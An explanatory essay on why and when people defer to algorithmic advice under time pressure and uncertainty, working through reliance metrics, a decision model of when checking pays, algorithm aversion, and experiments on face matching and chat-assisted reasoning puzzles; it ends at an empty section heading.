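# Learned helplessness and deference to algorithms under time pressure and uncertainty

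## What deference is and how experiments measure it

Deference to an algorithm means adopting a computer system's answer instead of one's own judgment, whether or not that is wise. The system might score patients' risk in a hospital, rank job applicants or answer questions in a chat, and the person using it usually keeps the formal right to decide. Research began in aviation and healthcare, where people have worked with automated aids for decades, and now covers many tasks in which software makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. Researchers are often interested in people who are short of time or unsure of the answer.

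Emergency doctors often face both time pressure and uncertainty. For example, a doctor near the end of a night shift might have a patient with chest pain, a heart trace she cannot read with confidence, and six people waiting. She leans towards sending him home, but the screen beside his record shows a recommendation to admit him, and she admits him. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) uses emergency medicine as its leading example of work that demands both speed and accuracy.

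A common account of what happens to such a doctor, that night and over the following months, joins five claims:

1. Time pressure makes people defer more.
2. Uncertainty makes people defer more.
3. Deferring shifts responsibility for the outcome away from the person.
4. Repeated deferring teaches people that their own effort does not matter.
5. That belief makes them defer more later on.

Parts of this account have already been published. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) list time pressure and low domain knowledge among the circumstances in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they write that such people "defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to it. The two claims about effort draw on the theory of learned helplessness, which describes the passivity that follows when people experience outcomes they could not control.

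Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A rushed doctor may accept more recommendations but feel just as responsible for them as before, or she may feel less responsible but still believe that careful work changes what happens to her patients. A short timed experiment can test whether haste raises deference. Testing the claims about effort requires following the same people through many decisions, asking what they believe about their own effort, and then observing what they do when effort would improve the outcome.

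### Deference and the concepts around it

Small changes to the scene in the emergency department separate deference from the things people most often confuse with it.

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is acting on that party's advice. A doctor can trust a system and still not defer to it, as when she thinks highly of it but sends a patient home against its recommendation. She may also accept a recommendation from software she thinks mediocre because she has no time to question it. Attitude and behaviour are somewhat related. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores for reliance on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it. That accounts for about 18% of the variation, so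 a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

Automation bias is the use of a system's output as a substitute for looking and checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a doctor who would normally open a new blood result leaves it unopened because the system has already made a recommendation. Automation bias produces errors of commission, as when she follows a recommendation that the blood result would have shown to be wrong. It also produces errors of omission, as when she misses an abnormal value because she was waiting for a warning that never appeared. An experiment in which advice always appears cannot detect errors of omission, because they involve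 no advice to follow.

Suppose instead that the doctor uses the software only to calculate a risk score from the patient's age, heart trace and blood result. She then weighs the score against how the patient looks and what he tells her. This is cognitive offloading, which means giving part of a mental task to a tool while still reasoning about the result. People also do this whenever they use a calculator.

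In the original scene, she leaned towards sending the patient home. In the last variation, she reads the recommendation before she has thought about the patient, writes it into the notes and comes to regard it as her own conclusion. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from automation bias because automation bias refers to particular errors, whereas surrender is a general disposition to stop deliberating. They accept that letting a statistically superior system answer a question can be the best thing to do.

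Deference is the broadest of these ideas because it concerns which answer a person adopts, however they came to adopt it. The doctor may have reasoned, correctly, that the software reads heart traces better than she does, or she may have been too tired to reason. An observer who sees only her click can't tell which. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to appear as low override rates, shorter justifications and confidence that stays high even when the answer is wrong. The override rate is the weakest of those signs because deliberately choosing to follow a good system lowers it just as much. A stronger case for surrender would need a record of what people opened and how long they spent on it, or an account of their reasons.

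### Own answer first, or advice first

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers alone, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. Haduong and Smith (2024) ran a typical one in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their 302 participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or deceptive, a task on which unaided people score about 55%, barely better than chance. For each of 24 reviews, participants gave a judgment and a confidence rating, saw the AI's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their judgment. The AI was right on half of the reviews. After two practice items, participants received no feedback, which was meant to keep their trust in the AI constant from one review to the next.

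Because the same person answers the same question before and after seeing the advice, the change between the two answers is a fair measure of the advice's influence. Researchers can then isolate the effect of one feature of the advice by varying it at random between participants. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people how many faces a photograph of a crowd contained and, in their first experiment, gave everyone the true number as advice. They labelled this advice as coming from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images for some participants and as the average guess of 5,000 people for others. Participants moved about 11 percentage points further towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and the label must have caused this difference because nothing else varied.

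This design requires everyone to form a judgment before the advice appears, which rules out surrender in the strict sense. Designers use this step to reduce overreliance (following wrong advice), and Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did so. They add that experts who have already done the work unaided may pay less attention to later advice, even when it is good. Experiments with this design therefore probably show less deference than would occur in an emergency department where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

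An experiment can also show the advice together with the case, as much of the software in use does. Some people may then never form a view of their own. Others may anchor on the advice, which means that their judgment stays too close to the first information they see. Adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and Swaroop and colleagues expect people to stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry.

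When people see the advice before they answer, the researcher has no unaided first answer to compare with their decision. If a doctor's decision matches the advice on the screen, she may have deferred, or she may have reached the same conclusion by herself. A comparison group that works without advice partly solves this problem. Suppose unaided people get 60% of a set of cases right, and people who see wrong advice on those cases get 40% right. The advice lowered the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the researcher can't tell which individuals it misled.

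Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty papers collected the person's own answer before showing the AI's advice, and four showed the advice from the beginning; some did both. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 papers, and seven papers used a simulated AI, so this evidence comes from conditions very different from a doctor's night shift.

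### The measures, worked through 100 decisions

Several measures recur across the field. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for most of them, under slightly different names. The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

- Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)
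- Follow rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all advised decisions. The override rate is the remainder.
- Switch rate = decisions changed to the system's answer ÷ decisions on which person and system first disagreed
- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases in which the person was at first wrong and the system right
- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ cases in which the person was at first right and the system wrong

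An invented data set shows how they differ. A doctor decides whether to admit or send home each of 100 patients. On her own, she is right about 70 of them, and the system is right about 80. Both are right about 60 patients and both are wrong about 10. Only the system is right about another 20, and only the doctor is right about the remaining 10. After seeing the system's advice, she changes from the wrong decision to the right one for 15 of those 20 patients, and from the right decision to the wrong one for 4 of those 10.

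She and the system agreed on 70 patients at first, and she switched to its advice on 19 of the other 30. Her final decisions therefore match the advice for 89 patients, a follow rate of 89%, and her switch rate is 19 out of 30, or 63%. Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%. She ends with 81 correct decisions, more than she made alone and one more than the system. The table compares her with three other doctors who started with the same answers and saw the same advice.

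| How the doctor treats the advice | Follow rate | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Switches mostly when the system is right | 89% | 63% | 75% | 60% | 81 |
| Switches equally often, at worse moments | 89% | 63% | 45% | 0% | 69 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |

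A doctor who never looks at the screen still has a follow rate of 70%, because her own decisions match the system's that often. Two doctors with the same follow rate and the same switch rate can differ by twelve correct decisions, with one scoring lower than she would have unaided. The doctor who follows every recommendation makes ten more correct decisions than she would have made alone. A high follow rate therefore doesn't prove error, and it is informative only alongside the system's accuracy, the person's accuracy, and some record of the cases in which she switched.

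*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this point. It defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation, separates this from the ability to tell cases apart, and compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. People can fall short of that decision-maker by following recommendations too often or too seldom, and by failing to tell cases apart. The two doctors at 89% differ only in how well they tell cases apart.

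Weight of advice requires numerical estimates, so suppose the doctor who scored 81 also states the chance that each patient needs a bed, and admits at 50% or above. For one patient she starts at 30%, the system gives 80%, and she ends at 60%. Her weight of advice is (60 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.6, and she now admits the patient. For another patient she starts at 30% and the system gives 80%, but she ends at 40%. The weight is 0.2 and she sends him home, which the follow rate counts as a refusal even though the advice changed her estimate. If she went 0.6 of the way in all 19 switches and 0.2 of the way in all 11 refusals, her average over the 30 disagreements is about 0.45. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Like the follow rate, it measures how much the advice influenced her, but not whether that influence led to error. In the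 first two experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always the true answer, so every step towards it was an improvement.

The word "overreliance" needs the same care. This doctor ended up agreeing with 14 of the system's 20 wrong recommendations, and a researcher could report an overreliance rate of 70%. But she had made 10 of those 14 mistakes before she saw any advice. As Raees and Papangelis explain, the traditional way of counting includes such cases, whereas the method of Schemmer and colleagues sets them aside and looks only at the 10 patients on whom she was right and the system wrong. The advice misled her on 4 of them. Both figures are accurate, and a reader who meets 70% in one paper and 40% in another could easily take them for a disagreement about human nature. (Underreliance, the rejection of advice that is right, is 5 out of 80 by the traditional count and 5 out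 of 20 by the other.)

The choice of denominator also affects follow rates for chat assistants. Shaw and Nave let participants choose whether to consult an assistant and computed follow rates only over the trials in which they did. This gives a higher rate than dividing by all trials would.

An experiment by He and colleagues found the same pattern as the example of the invented doctors. It gave 249 people logic questions in batches of six, with correct advice on four and misleading advice on two. In the first batch, people who underestimated their own score matched the advice on 70% of questions, and people who judged their score accurately matched it on 69%. Their switch rates were also close, at 50% and 53%. But relative self-reliance was 67% among the underestimators and 41% among the accurate judges, and final accuracy was 72% and 61%. The follow rate and the switch rate can therefore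 miss large differences in how well people use advice. The results do not show that modesty improves judgment, since people with high scores have more room to underestimate them.

The two relative measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that only highlighted features of the case. People accepted more good corrections but also gave up more right answers. Both effects had wide intervals, from about 1% or less to well over 20%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect on how often people followed advice was no different for right and wrong advice. People followed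 both somewhat more often, which helps as long as the advice is right more often than not.

### What a long series of trials does to people

Participants in these experiments usually make many decisions. Among the trials reviewed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), the median number of decisions per person is 28 and the maximum is 4,680. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) noticed that well-known findings of overreliance came from sessions of 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row, and suspected that the long run of tasks itself caused some of the overreliance.

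In one experiment, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each subject's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction displayed above the text. Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the experiment measured overreliance at ten points. Some participants worked straight through, while others took at least an hour between blocks.

Overreliance increased as the series went on. On the fitted line for people who worked straight through, the share who agreed with the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time they spent on a biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. This fits the suspicion, but short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance, as they should have if the suspicion were right. The trend analysis found higher overreliance in the short-session groups, although a comparison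 of each person's overall rate found no significant difference. The upward trend appeared in every group except the people who worked in short sessions and saw no explanations.

One possible reason is that the breaks did little to relieve the tedium, since participants commented at the end of the study that the many separate sessions were annoying. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open and offer a rival explanation, that people may come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the tasks are arranged. With 47 people across four conditions, the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right. Participants also saw the prediction from the start, so some cases of agreement with a wrong prediction may be mistakes that a hasty reader would have made without it.

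This complicates any test of the claims about effort. If people learned from repeated deferring that their own work was pointless, they would defer more and spend less time as the trials went on. Boredom would produce the same changes, and so would growing familiarity with a system that is right four times out of five. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask people what they think their effort achieves and track reliance from trial to trial. This experiment did not include that question, and Raees and Papangelis find that few studies try to track reliance this way.

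## When following the algorithm is the better choice

Calling someone's deference a mistake requires a standard for what they should have done instead. In the simplest case, a doctor cannot tell the system's good advice from its bad advice. She should always follow it if the system is right more often than she would be in the time she has. If the system is right for 80% of patients and she is right for 70%, she would be right for 75% of them by following it on a random half, and for 80% by following it every time.

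Time pressure can make following an algorithm the better choice because it lowers a clinician's accuracy but usually doesn't affect the algorithm's. Suppose she would be right about 85% of patients with twenty minutes for each, and about 70% with three. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time, she should trust her own judgment when she has twenty minutes and follow the algorithm when she has three. She should therefore defer much more often under time pressure. If an experiment shows that hurried people defer more, that alone doesn't show they are making a mistake. The experiment also needs a group that works without advice under the same deadline, to measure how far unaided accuracy fell.

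### Warranted and unwarranted deference

Deference is warranted when following the system had the best prospects of any choice available to the person, given what they could know and the time they had.

Overreliance depends on how the advice turned out. Suppose a doctor would be right about 70 patients in 100 on her own, but follows a system that is right about 80. She over-relies each time she was right and the system was wrong. If she cannot tell which advice is bad, following the system for every patient is still the best choice she could have made.

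Raees and Papangelis treat appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That is a sensible goal for a designer, but it is too strict for judging an individual, because someone who cannot tell them apart fails whatever she does. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) instead asks whether reliance fits the evidence about what a system can do. Such a person can meet that standard.

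In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 participants to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. The participants received guidance that was right only half the time, so following it offered no advantage. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. There was no such link with trust in humans among those who believed the guidance came from humans. The researchers did not assign the attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the result.

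### When checking pays

Most people who work with an aid neither follow it blindly nor ignore it. They read the recommendation, look the case over, and sometimes overrule the system. Whether this improves on simply following depends on five quantities:

- p, the system's accuracy
- d, the chance that checking catches and corrects an error
- f, the chance that checking overturns a correct answer
- L, the loss from each error
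- c, the cost of a check, including the time it takes

The system is right in a share p of cases and wrong in the remaining 1 − p. Checking corrects a fraction d of the wrong answers but also makes a fraction f of the right answers wrong.

- Accuracy after checking = p + (1 − p)d − pf
- Checking pays only if [(1 − p)d − pf]L > c

Suppose a system is right 92.3% of the time (p = 0.923, a figure from an experiment on face matching), and a checker catches half of its errors (d = 0.5) but wrongly overturns one correct answer in twenty (f = 0.05). In 1,000 cases the system makes 77 errors. The checker corrects about 38 of them but also overturns about 46 of the 923 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 92.3% to about 91.5%, so checking would be a mistake even if it took no time.

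This is one reason people with an aid often do worse than the aid alone. When a system is usually right, the person checking it has few errors to catch and many correct answers she could wrongly change. To break even, her chance of overturning a wrong answer must be p ÷ (1 − p) times her chance of overturning a right one, where p is the probability that the system is right. The table keeps the checker's skill fixed and changes only the system.

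| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after checking (d = 0.5, f = 0.05) | Break-even ratio of d to f |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 86.0% | 4 |
| 92.3% | 91.5% | 12 |
| 98% | 94.1% | 49 |

The same person improves on any system that is right less than about 91% of the time and does worse than any system that is right more often. In practice, her skill will vary with the system's accuracy. The few errors that a very good system makes may be harder to catch, which lowers d, but she may also hesitate longer before overruling it, which lowers f.

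Even when checking improves accuracy, it may not be worth the time. If the checker overturned only one correct answer in fifty, she would raise accuracy by two percentage points, and checking would be worthwhile if an error did at least fifty times as much harm as a check. On a busy night, each minute she spends on one patient comes out of another's care, so each check does more harm. Haste probably also makes her checks worse.

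The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but often they are not. Sending home a patient with a heart attack is far worse than giving a bed to someone who did not need it. A doctor who double-checks only the recommendations to send people home may prevent harm while lowering her overall accuracy. People do not always weigh errors by their severity. In the preprint *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, experienced participants leaned towards the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

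In field studies, checking an algorithm's recommendations has sometimes improved decisions and sometimes made them worse. In Irlenbusch's survey, Awuah and colleagues compared ways of screening teachers in Ghana and found that full automation beat human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. Wang and colleagues found that people improved loan evaluations when they corrected bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information for questioning the advice. The formula predicts this larger benefit if extra information raises d more than it raises f.

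### Hard cases for the accuracy rule

A system that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate on the case at hand. Suppose one patient in ten has a pacemaker, and the system with 92.3% overall accuracy is right about only 60% of these patients and about 95.9% of the rest. A doctor with the same checking skill as before should check the pacemaker patients, where she raises accuracy from 60% to 77%, and follow the system for everyone else. Overall accuracy then reaches 94%, which is higher than if she followed the system for every patient or checked every patient. The rule still holds if p means the system's accuracy on cases like this one, as far as the person can tell.

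Such cases are hard to recognise. Irlenbusch describes a study in which Fügener and colleagues found that collaboration beat AI alone when the AI chose which tasks to pass to humans. When humans chose, they struggled because they could not accurately identify which tasks were hard for them. Anyone who wants to overrule a system can usually find an exception, but a feeling that this patient is somehow different is much weaker grounds for one than a pacemaker on the record.

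A person's check on the system is also less useful when the two err on the same cases. In the earlier example, the doctor is right about 70 patients in 100 and the system is right about 80, with both wrong about 10. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 6. Because their errors overlap more than that, her own judgment is right on 10 of the system's 20 errors instead of 14, so even a perfectly attentive check that relied on it could catch only half. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. When they agree, the shared answer is right 86% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

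When a doctor and an algorithm tend to make the same errors, checking one against the other is less useful. The choice between following the algorithm and deciding alone stays the same, because it depends only on how accurate each is. A check is more useful if the doctor looks at something the system did not use, such as the patient's account of the pain. Deference can also create shared errors. Irlenbusch reports another experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgments more alike, which made the group less accurate. A second doctor is therefore a better safeguard if they have not read the algorithm's recommendation.

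The accuracy rule also assumes that only accuracy matters, which may not be true of some decisions. A claimant about to lose a disability benefit may have a right to an official who hears her account, weighs it and can answer for the decision. Irlenbusch cites work by Hannon, Ciriello and Gal for the view that people can resist AI on principle, for reasons of agency, dignity or duty, so their resistance should not automatically count as irrational.

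If an official is right 70% of the time and the system 80%, relying on human judgment produces ten more wrong decisions per hundred, many of which harm claimants. Some claimants would gladly give up the hearing for better odds of a correct decision. But where claimants are entitled to human judgment, time pressure no longer justifies deferring to the system. An official who approves a recommendation in five seconds may reach the more accurate answer, but has not given the claimant the judgment she was due, so officials need more time to consider each case.

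### Abandoning algorithms and preferring them

Underreliance is the opposite error. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for it. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

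The model was the better bet, with an average bonus of $1.78 against $1.38 for people's own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. The effect recurred in a task on airline passengers, where human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both records saw the model do better, and people in this position were still among the least likely to choose it. (In one of the airline studies the effect was no longer statistically significant among only those who had seen the model win.)

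People lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but did not consistently lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own errors. Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified. In one airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed 6. They expected to rank about 17 perfectly themselves and managed about 2. The model was still the better forecaster, so abandoning it was a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

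Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to favour the human advice.

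The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues measured reactions before people had seen the algorithm make any errors. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model perform also tended to prefer it or were indifferent. People's preference for the algorithm also depends on the alternative. In Logg and colleagues' airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

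People who prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's may still follow it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice combined estimates from 314 other people. They should have adopted it outright, but on average they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had the same algorithmic advice.

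Recent reviews mostly examine when people favour AI and when they favour humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations), and favoured humans otherwise (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task where people favour AI, and adds that coders rated the perceived capability of AI in each study. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a smaller average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21), which had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

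These averages describe whom people prefer, but whether a preference for AI is right depends on how good the AI is. Irlenbusch therefore rejects both aversion and appreciation as general descriptions of people, and his survey includes experiments in which people erred in each direction. Filiz and colleagues found that forecasters became less averse to an algorithm as feedback showed them how its performance compared with their own. In an earlier study by Dietvorst and colleagues, however, people turned away from the algorithm after seeing both records. Chevrier and colleagues found that people followed deficient advice more readily from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

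## How time pressure changes reliance on advice

Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people defer more to advice. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that it does robust, and uses the claim to validate a new measure of how much people rely on AI. In that study, programmers build a web application in either one hour or four, and those with one hour are supposed to score higher if the measure is valid. This test depends on the claim being true. One of the seven works cited to support the claim is Haduong and Smith's study of hotel reviews, whose first version (2024) and later versions (2025) reach different conclusions.

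Researchers also use "time pressure" to mean at least three different things. A presentation limit restricts how long a person can see the evidence, as when a doctor glimpses a heart trace before a colleague takes it away. A response deadline restricts how long she has to answer, even if the trace stays in front of her. Workload is the number of cases she must get through in a shift, though she can spend more time on some than on others. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) mentions passport control, where officers have a reported target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. A target like that combines a soft deadline with a heavy workload.

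Presentation limits and response deadlines both make unaided work worse, at least when people compare faces. A person with no deadline who saw the evidence for only two seconds has little to go on but plenty of time to think about advice. A deadline of a few seconds may leave no time to think about the advice, even if the person has all the evidence.

### Two seconds to look at a face

Hua and colleagues asked 129 people in the United States whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair appeared for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Every participant judged 26 pairs at each duration. For each pair, they gave a first answer, saw a facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants this in the instructions.

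The researchers had planted the system's errors. The real network they used got all 78 pairs right, so they reversed its answer on six, mostly pairs it had nearly got wrong. Each block of 26 pairs contained two of these errors.

| Time to see the faces | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Pairs on which people changed their answer | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
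|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

(The figures before advice follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

Advice helped people most when they had seen the faces for the shortest time, raising accuracy by 14.8 percentage points at 2 seconds compared with 12.2 points at 10. The difference was small but statistically significant. People also changed their answers more often at 2 seconds than at 10, which Hua and colleagues describe as greater reliance on the system.

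But a shorter look also made people's first answers worse, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more occasions to change their minds. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this, and by a rough calculation, most of the extra reliance came from people being wrong more often. Their totals imply that people were at first right on about 44% of the pairs that the system got wrong. If that share was similar at every limit, people disagreed with the system on about 36% of pairs at 2 seconds and 31% at 10, and they changed their answer on about 49% of those disagreements at 2 seconds and 47% at 10. Their switch rate barely changed, although the gap would be a few points wider if their first answers to the pairs the system got wrong were worse at 2 seconds.

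On average, participants did not rely on the system too much. Someone who copied its every verdict would have scored 92.3%, at least 12 percentage points more than participants did under any time limit. Participants knew how accurate the system was but still overruled many of its correct verdicts.

When the system was wrong, people became less accurate after seeing its verdict, because some who had been right gave up their answer. As the last column of the table shows, their accuracy fell by 44.4% of its starting level with a 2-second limit and by 31.1% with a 10-second limit. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The system made two errors in each block, so the percentages rest on only about 110 correct first answers at each limit. The experiment is too small to establish whether time pressure makes people accept more of the system's errors.

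The faces disappeared before people gave either answer, so nobody could look again after seeing the system's verdict. A passport officer, by contrast, can compare the document with the traveller a second time. One of the most plausible effects of time pressure is that people skip this second look, and the experiment could not detect that. It does measure fairly well how people treat advice when their own evidence is weak.

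This was also Hua and colleagues' second attempt at the experiment. They first used an easier set of faces, the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, and found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant despite a large sample. They suspected that participants had done too well unaided for the advice to help much, so they preregistered a new experiment with harder faces. They report the failed attempt openly, and their explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that seeing the faces only briefly increases reliance on advice only when it makes the task hard.

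### Thirty seconds to solve a puzzle

Shaw and Nave instead used response deadlines and a chat assistant that people could ignore. In all their experiments, participants answered seven short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind at once.

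Participants with access to the assistant had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same page as each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short justification. Participants decided whether to consult it and what to do with its answer.

Study 1 had no time limit. Of its 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

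The figure of 79.8% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves. In the fairer comparison, with people who worked alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all the puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong. People chose to open the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles, so if the advice mattered only when they did, it lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 points, which is still a large effect. Access to the assistant also raised the average confidence rating to 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

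In Study 2, Shaw and Nave added a deadline, which they expected to increase reliance on the assistant. They gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle, with a visible countdown, while another 257 had no time limit. Everyone had the assistant for all but one puzzle, chosen at random to measure how they did without it. Late answers counted as wrong.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
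| Accuracy with the assistant available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline lowered accuracy but did not raise deference on any of these measures. Hurried people consulted the assistant slightly less often and followed its wrong answers slightly less often. Together, these rates mean they took a wrong answer from it on roughly 36% of the puzzles where it offered one, compared with 40% for people with no limit. Shaw and Nave tested whether the deadline's effect on how often people followed the assistant differed between right and wrong answers, and found no significant difference (p = 0.10). They do not report testing whether the deadline changed how often people followed it overall, so the results show no sign of an increase but do not establish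 a decrease.

In Shaw and Nave's study, participants with a deadline often showed cognitive surrender, and those with unlimited time did so just as often. The result therefore doesn't show that the deadline caused the surrender, though the study is easy to misquote that way because Shaw and Nave name time pressure among the likely causes.

In the table, people under the deadline followed the assistant less often when it was right (67.4%) than when it was wrong (72.3%). People who ran short of time may have typed the first number that came to mind. That number would often be the tempting wrong answer, so they would seem to follow the assistant when it was wrong and overrule it when it was right. Late answers may have added to the effect. If so, some of the 72.3% reflects people's own hunches, and the deadline may have reduced real deference by more than the table shows.

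Shaw and Nave also conclude that good advice protected people from the effects of the deadline, but there is little sign of this in their data. Among those who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with right advice was 80.0% without a time limit and 71.3% with one. Among those who used it once or never, accuracy was 51.5% without a limit and 34.0% with one. But people chose how often to use the assistant, and those who can make good use of a chat window in 30 seconds may be quicker in general. Right advice raised accuracy a great deal with or without a limit, but when Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without the assistant and with right advice.

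### What blind following would have cost

The assistant was right about half the time, so someone who copied its answer to every puzzle would have scored about 50%, if they could do so within the time limit. People under the deadline scored 32.6% on the puzzle they did alone, so copying would have raised their score by about 17 percentage points. People with no limit scored 46.9% alone, so copying would have raised their score by only about 3 points.

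On these puzzles, an assistant no better than a coin toss still did better than a hurried person, because the puzzles are designed to make quick thinking fail. The accuracy rule would therefore have favoured following the assistant, especially under the deadline, for anyone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Participants knew that the assistant was an AI chatbot but not how often it was right, and in Study 2 they got no feedback after each puzzle on whether their answer was correct. Someone who expected the assistant to be right more often than not had a reason to follow it and learned nothing that would have changed their mind. But their lack of caution did no harm on average only because Shaw and Nave happened to set the assistant's accuracy higher than hurried people could reach alone. If it had been right on one puzzle in five, people under the deadline who behaved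 the same way would have done worse than if they had worked alone.

Under the 30-second deadline, frequent users of the assistant got 71.3% of the puzzles right when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, an average of about 42%. With no time limit, they averaged about 50%, no better than people who hardly used it. Thirty seconds is not long to type a question to a chat assistant, read the reply and solve a puzzle.

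### Advice on the screen from the start

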